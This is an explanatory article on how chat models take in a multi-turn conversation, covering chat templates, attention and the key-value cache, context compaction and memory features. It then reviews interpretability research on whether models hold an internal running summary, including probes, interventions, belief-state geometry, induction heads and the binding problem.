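# Do chat models represent the conversation internally, and can they tell us?

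## How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model is a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) trained further to answer messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. People talk to these models over many turns, where a turn is one message from the user or the model, and the answers usually fit what came before. For example, a user can write "the cheaper one" about options mentioned earlier and get a sensible reply. If the user asks how the model does this, it will describe a mechanism, often with some confidence.

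Whether the description is right is partly an empirical question. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, can record the numbers a model computes while it handles a conversation, and change them to see what happens. This lets them look for something inside the model that represents the conversation, and test whether the model's account of itself depends on that representation. Both inquiries start from the information a model has when it writes a reply, which is less than a user might assume from the chat window.

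Suppose a user asks a chat model for a restaurant in the north of a city, and the model suggests one. The user changes the area to the centre, and the model suggests another. The user then asks which area came first, and the model correctly answers the north. Finally, the user asks how it keeps track of all this, and it replies, "I keep a running summary of our conversation and update it." A person with a notepad could truthfully say this, but nothing in the exchange shows whether it is true of the model.

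### One text, sent again at every turn

A language model receives a conversation as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a paper about a browser tool for looking inside language models.

Software uses a chat template to turn a list of messages into one sequence. Each message has a role, usually "user", "assistant" (the model) or "system" (instructions from whoever runs the application). The template joins the messages and puts markers at the boundaries to show who wrote what. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, compares two chat models trained from the same base model. One uses markers around each user message,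 while the other uses a label for each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

The template usually ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, since the model only continues a sequence. The last position before the answer is the reply position, and the computation there produces the answer's first token. Software then appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again to produce the next one.

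A model's context is all the text it has when it writes a reply, including instructions, earlier turns and anything the application adds. By default, the developer has to send the context again with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the developer interface to Claude as stateless and tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that the developer sends only the new message. The earlier turns still go into the model, and OpenAI still bills all their tokens as input.

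The four requests in the restaurant search look like this. Each also begins with the system instructions and ends with the marker that opens the model's turn.

| Request | Messages in the context | What the newest message adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The user wants a restaurant in the north |
| 2 | 3 | The user changes the area to the centre |
| 3 | 5 | The user asks which area came first |
| 4 | 7 | The user asks how the model keeps track |

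At the third request, the context includes the word "north" in the user's first message, so the model can answer from that. By the fourth request, the context also includes the model's correct answer. None of the four requests contains a summary, so if the model has one, it must form inside the model as it processes the text.

The developer resends the whole history, including the model's side of it, and Anthropic points out that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. A developer could insert a turn in which the model recommends a restaurant in the south, and the template would label it exactly like a real one. A developer can also write the beginning of the reply, called a prefill, and have the model continue from there. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept prefills through Anthropic's interface, while newer ones return an error. Open models have no such limit, and Hugging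 Face's library has a setting for prefills.

### What happens inside one layer

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each token and layer are its activations. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to without replacing what earlier layers put there.

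A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. For each position t, the layer multiplies the residual stream by three matrices, fixed during training, and gets three new vectors:

- a query, q_t, which encodes what kind of information this position is looking for;
- a key, k_t, which encodes what kind of query should find this position;
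- a value, v_t, which holds the information that a position looking here will receive.

The layer then compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and mixes the values according to how well they match:

output_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} a_{t,s} · v_s, with a_{t,s} = softmax_s(q_t · k_s / √d)

The product q_t · k_s is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Each of these vectors has d entries, and dividing by the square root of d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose only three tokens mattered at the reply position, with scores after the division of 4 for "centre", 2 for "north" and 0 for "restaurant". The weights would be about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the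 output would be mostly the value stored at "centre", with a little of the value at "north". Real layers do this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own matrices. Another matrix maps the heads' combined output back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

The second part, a multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately and also adds its result to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts each position's vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. When the model writes a reply, it uses only the probabilities at the last position to choose the next token.

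The condition s ≤ t in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. In the restaurant search, the activations at "north" in the user's first message therefore depend only on that token and whatever precedes it. The user's later change of mind cannot alter them, so at the fourth request they are the same as at the first (up to rounding), and nothing in them marks the north as out of date. If the model represents the area as now being the centre, that representation must be at the word "centre" or a later position.

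Information about the area can go from the token "centre" to the reply position in a single attention step. It can also travel in stages, where a position in between picks it up, combines it with other information over the next few layers, and makes the result available to later positions through its own keys and values. The direct route resembles looking something up in a transcript, while the staged route could, in principle, support a summary that the model updates as the conversation goes on. The architecture permits both, so experiments are needed to find out how models retrieve something said earlier.

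The design alone limits what later positions can read from earlier ones. At each layer, a later position can read only what an earlier position had in its residual stream before that layer's attention step. Whatever the final layer adds is used only to predict the next token at that position, so it can affect later positions only through the token produced. Later positions can therefore access most, but not all, of the earlier processing. Whether models can use that access to recall what they did is a separate question.

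### The key-value cache

Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay valid as the text grows, and there is no need to compute them again. Software stores them for every layer in a key-value cache. Each new token adds one key and one value per attention head in each layer, and its query runs against everything already there. (Old queries are of no further use, so software does not keep them.)

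Providers also keep this cache for a while between requests, which is the nearest thing to a memory that persists from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives it a lifetime of five minutes or one hour, after which the company deletes it. The cache saves computation but adds no information. If a user comes back the next morning to ask which area came first, the cache is gone, but as long as the application sends the same history, the model computes the same keys and values again from that text.

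In its guide to Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic explains that reusing the cache requires an exact match from the start of the request, and that a change anywhere in the matching part means recomputing everything after it. This is because, under the attention formula, later tokens may have drawn on the altered one, so their activations may now be wrong. If the user had asked for the south in the first message, the activations at each later token could be different, even where the words were identical.

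### What applications do to the history

Applications often change the conversation history before sending it to the model, usually because long contexts cost money, reach a size limit or make answers worse.

The crudest change is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can do this on a rolling "first in, first out" basis. Developers who use Anthropic's API directly get an error when their input is too long. The cloud platform CloudBase lets developers choose between getting an error and discarding the earliest messages until the rest fits, according to its *Context Management*.

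A gentler method replaces old turns with a summary, which both Anthropic and OpenAI call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary on the company's servers, either when the developer asks for it or when the context passes a set length. The developer can choose to keep recent turns word for word. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an alternative that runs in the developer's own software. In its example, one message of two or three thousand tokens replaces a task history of nearly 100,000. That message carries the assistant label, though the developer may have had a different, cheaper model write it. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward. The item is not meant to be human-readable, so the developer cannot check what it preserved.

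Applications selectively remove material from the context. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, mostly hidden from the user, and providers differ on whether that text stays in the context for the next turn. By default, OpenAI leaves out reasoning from earlier turns for models older than GPT-5.6 but includes it for GPT-5.6 models. The reasoning is also dropped when a developer switches to another model family mid-conversation. Anthropic keeps it on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and on most of its other recent models, but removes it on older ones. So when a user asks why the model picked a particular restaurant, the reasoning behind that choice may no longer be in the context. Anthropic's context editing can also replace old tool results, such as those from web searches, with placeholders.

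Other changes add text. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that can influence a reply. It adds that a remembered location or dietary preference can refine a restaurant search, so the user in the example might get a vegetarian restaurant in the north without having mentioned meat in this conversation. ChatGPT can show sources below such a reply, but OpenAI warns that they may not include everything that influenced it. Claude has a similar memory feature, which is on by default for individual subscribers and free users.

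OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced the most elaborate system of this kind in 2026. A background process goes through many of a user's chats, writes a set of memories from them and revises the memories over time. A note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. The memories are literally a running summary, but they are text, and a process outside the conversation maintains them.

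### What the model can tell about all this

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues stress that while a model writes a reply, it has its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the text in its context. The weights may hold general facts about how applications treat long conversations, but the model can learn what an application has just done to this conversation only from traces in the text.

Some edits leave traces, such as a placeholder for a removed tool result or a summary with headings like "Current State", but simply cutting messages may leave none. If an application drops the first two messages of the restaurant search, the remaining conversation opens with a user asking to change the area to the centre. The model could guess from the word "change" that something came before. If the user had instead written "a restaurant in the centre, please", the model would have no such hint, and a model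 that answered "the centre" to the third question would be reporting its context correctly. The user may still see the request for the north on the screen. Anthropic designed its context editing so that the developer's application keeps the full history while Claude receives the edited one.

The amount of room left in the context is available to a model only if someone writes it in. Anthropic's interface inserts a running count of the remaining tokens for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, but not for newer ones such as Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The same is true of settings that affect how a model writes, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their temperature. Unless it is given the number, a model can at best infer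 it from how its own earlier text reads, much as an outsider would.

How the reply about the running summary could be true depends on what the application sent. If the application compacted the conversation, there is a summary, possibly written by the model, but it is ordinary text in the context. If the application sent all seven messages unchanged, the reply can be true only if it describes something in the activations. The user sees the same reply in both cases.

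## What would count as an internal representation of the conversation

Someone who asks whether a chat model "represents" a conversation could mean several things, and the architecture already answers for some of them.

| What the phrase can mean | In the restaurant search | What the architecture guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the transcript | "North" is in the context, and attention can reach it | That the words are within reach, though the model may still miss them |
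| A stored record at each earlier token | The activations at "north" may also carry the fact that this is an area the user asked for | That the activations exist, but not what they carry beyond the word itself |
| A running summary at the reply position | One state says that the area is now the centre | Nothing |
| A representation of the exchange as an exchange | Some state says that the user, rather than the model, wanted the change, and in what spirit and from what standpoint | Only that the context contains role markers |

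The answers in the example fit more than one row. A model with no running summary could answer every question correctly by looking up the relevant words when it needs them, just as a forgetful person can carry on a chat by scrolling back.

### When an internal state represents something

People in machine learning often call any activation between input and output a representation. In that sense, a chat model represents every conversation it processes, so the question of whether it does is trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science use the term more narrowly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adopts their usage, in which a representation encodes information in a form that the system can use.

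Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this into three criteria that researchers can test on a language model:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about some property of the input.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to do its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could get the property wrong.

Information has its technical meaning here. Let Z be the area the user currently wants and h the activations at the reply position, both taken across many conversations. Then

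I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the area before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. If users choose among four areas equally often, H(Z) is 2 bits. Activations that always give the area away carry all 2 bits, and unrelated activations carry none. The measure only makes sense across many conversations, because a single vector is uninformative to anyone who doesn't know how such vectors vary with the area.

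An activation can carry information about something in the conversation without representing it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow an argument for this from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that dogs reliably cause also correlates with certain patterns of light, and occasionally with a horse in bad light, so correlation can't establish that the state stands for dogs. Likewise, an activation that correlates with "the user wants the centre" may also correlate with "the centre is the last area anyone mentioned". If the user then says that the centre is still the plan, although a friend recommends the north, and the activation switches to the north, it was tracking the last area mentioned.

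How the rest of the system uses a state helps narrow down what the state represents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works. The map represents the streets because people use it to find their way, but it doesn't represent the ink because nobody uses the information about ink.

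Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A driver who keeps to the highways does just as well with a map that is wrong about everything else, and someone who misreads a perfect map gets lost, so accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure. That seems fair for representation in general, but for a running summary the possibility of error is useful evidence, because a summary, unlike a transcript, can fall behind the conversation. Suppose the user has switched from the north to the centre, but the model recommends another place in the north. If a state at the reply position still encodes "north", and correcting it fixes the recommendation, then the model was relying on an outdated state.

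The two philosophers also disagree about scope. Harding ties a representation to a particular task, while Yetman thinks it should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. Yetman's version fits the claim in the example better, because a summary of the conversation should affect the next recommendation, the answer to "which area do I want now?" and the model's reaction to a suggestion in the wrong part of town. A state that affected only one of these would be much narrower than what the model described.

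### A log file, a recurrent network and a table of wishes

An application's log file is a simpler system that shows how these criteria apply. It stores every message word for word, and an entry can be wrong if it is corrupted, but the file fails the test of use if no program ever reads it. Once the application reads the file to build the next request, the file is part of a larger system that uses it. It is still only a transcript, because the entry about the north stays unchanged and someone must read to the end to find the current area.

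A recurrent network reads one token at a time, carries a state of fixed size from each token to the next, and cannot look back at earlier tokens. If it names the current area correctly, the state must have carried that information, so this design comes close to guaranteeing a running summary. However, it guarantees only that a state exists, and that state may no longer contain information about the north by the time the user asks about it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this forced compression with the transformer, the attention-based design behind most chat models, whose memory grows with the text.

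Older dialogue systems for tasks like restaurant booking often kept an explicit table of the user's wishes, with entries for area, food and price. Such a table meets all three criteria. It carries the information, the system uses it to search its database, and a misheard word can make it wrong. It is also a running summary. However, once "centre" has overwritten "north", a system with only the table cannot recover which area came first. The chat model could identify the first area, so it must have something besides a table of current wishes.

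A designer labels the entries in such a table. Nobody labels a neural network's activations, so researchers have to work out what they carry.

### Probes: what a researcher can read

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the restaurant search, a researcher could run the model on 1,000 conversations that end with the user wanting either the north or the centre, and record the activations at the reply position in one layer. The researcher would then train the probe on 800 of these conversations and test how well it predicts the area in the other 200.

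Most probes are linear, meaning they score each answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the trained probe uses the first as its score for the centre and the second as its score for the north. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 88% for the centre and 12% for the north.

A probe's high accuracy might reflect what the probe learned more than what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a fixed random label, so that "north" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can only memorise random labels, because they have no linguistic content.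 The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn nearly anything. Which layer looks best can also depend on whether we measure accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second.

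Control tasks have problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot hold information about random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word contain enough information for a probe to predict the label. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it does not prove that the activations lack the real property.

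Newer work designs controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis still outperformed this control.

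If most users in the data ask about the north first and the centre later, a probe can predict the area from the number of turns, so the researcher should shuffle area labels only among conversations of equal length. The researcher should also test the probe on conversations of other lengths, because a direction in the activations may represent one thing early in a chat and something else later.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only what information a researcher can read from a model's activations, not whether the model uses it. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot extract.

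### Interventions: what the model uses

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing something inside it and observing the output. The main methods differ in what they change.

**Removing information.** In amnesic probing, researchers erase whatever a probe reads and see whether the model gets worse. If w is the direction that separates the two answers, the new activation is

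h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the example with two numbers, the direction separating centre from north is (1, −1). For h = (3, 1), the product h · w is 2 and ‖w‖² is also 2, so the formula subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (2, 2). The probe now gives each area a probability of 50%. If the model used this information, its recommendations should now vary between the two areas.

Harding insists that the output should get worse in the expected way. If an intervention removes information about whether a subject is singular or plural, the model should divide its probability between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" and "were", the researcher has probably damaged something else. Similarly, if the model recommends a hotel after the intervention, that does not show that it used the area. Harding therefore wants researchers to use further probes to check that other properties, such as the price range,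 have survived.

Barez and colleagues warn that if a model behaves the same after a representation is erased, this does not necessarily mean the model wasn't using it, because the model may have another copy of the information or another route to the same output. This problem is acute for conversations. A researcher can erase information about the area at the reply position in one layer, but attention in the next layer can retrieve it from the word "centre" earlier in the conversation.

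**Blocking attention.** A researcher can stop the reply position from attending to chosen tokens by setting their attention weights to zero. In the earlier attention example, "centre", "north" and "restaurant" had weights of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Blocking "centre" raises "north" to 88% and "restaurant" to 12%. If the model still recommends the centre when "centre" is blocked in every layer, the information must have reached the reply position through some other position. This method can help distinguish direct look-up of a word from retrieval through later tokens that have already picked up its information.

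**Swapping activations.** The researcher runs two conversations that differ only in the area, such as the centre and the south, and copies the activations at the reply position from the second run into the first. If the model then recommends a restaurant in the south, the copied activations were enough to change its answer. Copying only the part that the probe reads is a more specific test, because the whole vector may carry a lot of other information. The result still depends on which layer and position the researcher chose.

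In **concept injection**, the researcher adds a vector that represents a known concept, rather than activations from another run. One way to make a vector for "south" is to average the activations from conversations about the south and subtract the average for conversations about other areas. If adding the vector shifts the model's recommendations towards the south, the model can respond to the resulting internal state, although it might never produce such a state in an ordinary conversation.

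### Does good prediction require a record of the past?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect something like a running summary before anyone opens up a model. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from the mathematics of optimal prediction. They imagine text that comes from a process with hidden states, which an observer has to infer from the tokens. The observer's belief state is a probability for each hidden state, and every new token x changes it:

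η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η lists the probability of each hidden state before the token, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1 (**1** is a column of ones).

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, because only the fixed 0 and 1 can produce that pair. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next digit, but only the first observer knows that the digit after it will be 0. Observers in different belief states can therefore make the same next-token prediction.

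The argument that a good predictor must represent its past runs as follows:

1. Different pasts can call for different futures, even when they call for the same next token.
2. A predictor that treats two such pasts alike will predict worse than it could have at some later token.
3. Whatever the predictor keeps from the past must be in its current internal state.
4. Training rewards good prediction at every token, including later ones.
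5. A well-trained predictor's state must therefore distinguish all pasts with different futures, as a belief state does.

The argument works for a recurrent network if training gets close to the best possible prediction. The third premise fails for a transformer, which can access earlier tokens directly. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers. They propose, as a hypothesis to test experimentally, that the information should still be present at each position, spread across the layers of the residual stream.

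Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) state the objection as a theorem in *The Belief State Transformer*. A model can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector that produces its final prediction is not a belief state. In the digit example, that vector could be identical after "01" and "10", since the next digit has even odds in both cases, and the model could recover the difference one step later by looking at the digits again. Teoh and colleagues argue that because the model can look back, training does not push it to compress the past, so they add a second training objective that does.

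The theorem covers only what could happen in the final vector. Shai and colleagues studied what training does produce, using a small transformer trained on a process that gives two random digits and then a third showing whether the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. A linear map recovered the belief states from the activations. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). So the network had kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. However, the whole belief state appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so a search for a running summary in one layer could miss one like this.

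That network was tiny, and the study did not intervene on it. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted the models, without further training, with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, most of them newly designed. For each process and model, a linear probe on the best layer recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random belief states failed. The researchers then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with another. The models' predictions moved towards those the new state implied, most clearly when the change was in the last third of the layers. After changes in early layers, later layers often restored the original state, which can hide the effect of an intervention.

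This is good evidence that ordinary language models can form an up-to-date state from their context and use it. It does not fully answer the objection, because a belief state includes everything needed to predict the next token, so changing the state changes that information too. For many of the processes, the activations carried more information than the next prediction needed, but Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the extra information affects later predictions. Strings of letters are also very different from a chat about restaurants. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes a little closer by hiding a variable with eight states in text that reads like ordinary language. The residual stream of a model trained on this text carried a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs.

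### Why models learn features that the next token does not need

Although training scores a model only on next-token prediction, the model can still learn features that are useless for predicting the next token. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless in this sense if a perfect predictor of that token could do without it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors, and an error can shape the activations at a given position in three ways. First, the error can come from the prediction made at that position. Second, it can come from a later prediction that used those activations through attention, a route they call pre-caching. Third, all positions share the same weights, so a feature that is useful at one position gets computed at others too.

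In the restaurant search, the fact that the user wants the centre may not help the model predict the full stop after "centre", but it does help with the recommendation a few tokens later. Training can therefore lead the model to compute this fact at "centre" and store it there for later use, which is called pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues measured these effects in small transformers that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Such networks do more than memorise games. Yetman cites an earlier one that made legal moves 99.98% of the time even though its training data left out a quarter of the possible games. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes read those squares less accurately than the others, but better than chance. The researchers traced this to the training signal, in which direct learning had no clear effect on the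 irrelevant squares, while pre-caching and shared weights both helped the network represent them.

They also trained small language models on children's stories and blocked the pre-caching signal in some of them. The average prediction error rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still read grammatical features about as well as before. Storing information for later seems to matter for coherent text, even if simple grammar doesn't require it.

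Pre-caching means a model can keep more than what it needs to predict the next token. Training rewards storing useful information at earlier positions, where attention can find it later. This is a reason to expect a rich stored record, but with such a record the model has less need to carry a complete summary to the reply position.

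## How models find something said earlier

A chat model receives the whole conversation, but its reply may depend on very little of it. One way to test this is to remove some earlier turns and see whether the replies get worse.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reply when parts of the conversation history are removed. It used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten exchanges long. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered the user's later messages, and GPT-5 compared each reply with one written from the full history. In the table, "comparable" includes replies that were better or only slightly worse.

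| What the model received besides the newest message | Quality against full history |
|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each past reply | Comparable for 3 of 4 models |
| Only the last exchange | Comparable for 3 of 4 models |
| All user messages, and a placeholder for each past reply | Comparable for 1 of 4 models |
| Nothing | Worse for all 4 models |

Part of the explanation is that 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained, according to a language model that classified them. "Find me a restaurant in the centre" is self-contained, while "the cheaper one" is not. The question about which area came first is in between, because it depends on the user's first message but not on any of the model's replies.

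The past replies came from the original chat logs, so the models were mostly reading another model's words labelled as their own. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw replies it had written, and leaving those out often made little difference too.

A model's past replies can also cause errors in later ones. One user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE, but the model carried over a setting that belonged to UMAP. A model acting as judge found errors of this kind, which the researchers call context pollution, in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers then replaced the past replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 errors in the three most common categories recurred. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, but the absence of all 96 suggests that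 the content of the old replies, and not just their length, caused the errors. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although the researchers had inserted that text.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual model replies that affect the final answer. They used tasks such as maths and coding, in which a simulated user reveals the instructions bit by bit. They took a finished conversation, replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model regenerate its later replies. Across 237 conversations, this improved the final answer at 31.5% of positions, made no difference at 57.6% and worsened it at 10.8%.

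These figures probably understate how often past replies help. The researchers had picked conversations in which the model did worse than when it got all the instructions at once. In four of the six kinds of task, answers are either right or wrong, and every answer in the sample was wrong to begin with, so the edit could not make it worse. A broader, more balanced test neutralised all past replies in 2,973 conversations. On the right-or-wrong tasks, this corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers but made 14.7% of the right ones wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.22 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.13 on coding tasks.

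A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether it mattered to the model's answer. The answer can therefore depend on a few particular turns anywhere in the context, and something inside the model has to find them.

### Induction heads

The simplest and best-understood way models find something said earlier is the induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In this circuit, one kind of attention head continues a pattern from earlier in the text, relying on a second kind in an earlier layer. Together they follow the rule that if B came after A before, B is likely to come after A again.

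Suppose the model has recommended a restaurant called Casa Bruno and is now writing the name a second time:

1. At the first "Bruno", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "Casa" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, this information shapes the key at "Bruno", which now matches queries for a token that came after "Casa".
3. When the model writes "Casa" again, an induction head at that position produces such a query, attends to the first "Bruno" and takes in its value.
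4. This raises the probability of "Bruno" as the next token.

Researchers can find induction heads by giving a model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends 31 positions back, to the token that followed it in the first copy. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so the head must be using the context.

Induction heads appear during training at about the time the model's errors drop sharply, and many researchers have taken this as evidence that these heads underlie learning from context in general. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) ask whether they do in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Induction heads don't fully explain how a model finds something said earlier in a conversation, because a question rarely repeats the words that came just before its answer.

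### The binding problem

Suppose the user is booking a restaurant for friends and writes that Ana wants the north, Ben the south, Cleo the east and Dan the centre. To say where Dan wants to eat, the model has to match the areas to the right people as well as find the names and areas in the text. This is called the binding problem.

In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models use binding identifiers, vectors that work like matching tags. "Ana" and "north" would carry one tag, and "Ben" and "south" another. Later researchers thought that models find the answer by its position in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger point out that the strongest evidence for this came from lists of only two or three groups. They found three mechanisms working together in longer lists.

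The positional mechanism finds the number of the group the question is about. Dan is in the fourth group, so the reply position carries something like "fourth", and attention retrieves the area from that group.

The lexical mechanism uses the word "Dan" from the question. The activations at the reply position carry this word, and attention uses it to find the area whose activations link it to Dan. The activations at "centre" can include information about Dan because "centre" comes after his name in the list.

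The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. This is useful when the question runs the other way, as in "Who wants the east?" The answer, "Cleo", comes before "east" in the list, so the causal mask keeps information about "east" out of the representation of "Cleo". But the representation of "east" can include a pointer to "Cleo". When the question repeats "east", the model retrieves the pointer from the first "east" and uses it to find "Cleo".

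### Telling the three apart

In an ordinary conversation all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations at the reply position from one text into another, choosing the texts so that each mechanism would give a different answer. In terms of the restaurant search, the two texts could look like this:

| | Text that supplies the activations | Text that receives them |
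|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ben, north | Ana, north |
| Group 2 | Ana, east | Ben, south |
| Group 3 | Cleo, south | Cleo, east |
| Group 4 | Dan, centre | Dan, centre |
| Question | Where does Ana want to eat? | Where does Dan want to eat? |
| Normal answer | East | Centre |

If the copied activations carry "second group", the model should answer "south", because that is the area in the receiving text's second group. If they carry "Ana", it should answer "north". If they carry a pointer to "east", it should answer "east". An answer of "centre" would mean the copying had no effect.

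The copied activations might already contain the finished answer, "east". The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not occur in the receiving text, such as Ana wanting the harbour. The model did not give that answer when they copied activations from the last layer before retrieval, as expected if the activations held a pointer with nothing to point at, but it did when they copied from the next layer. The model had apparently retrieved the answer between those two layers.

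The same pattern appeared in all nine models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position largely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from groups close to the right position. So for the tenth of 20 friends, the positional signal might only narrow the answer to friends near the tenth. Position had even less influence in the middle of longer lists.

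The other two mechanisms are more precise. Of these two, the lexical mechanism contributed more when the answer was the last item in its group, as with "Where does Ana want to eat?", and the reflexive mechanism contributed more when the answer was the first item, as with "Who wants the east?"

To check whether the three were enough, the researchers fitted a formula that gives each group i a score:

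Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the position in the list. Each 1{…} equals 1 for the group its signal points to and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and w_lex and w_ref also vary with the position. The positional signal therefore spreads across the groups near i_P, while the lexical and reflexive signals each add weight to a single group.

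On a task about musicians, the formula's probabilities matched those of a small Gemma model with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A version using position alone, which put all the probability on the group at position i_P, scored 0.44. This was lower than the 0.5 scored by spreading the probability evenly over all 20 groups.

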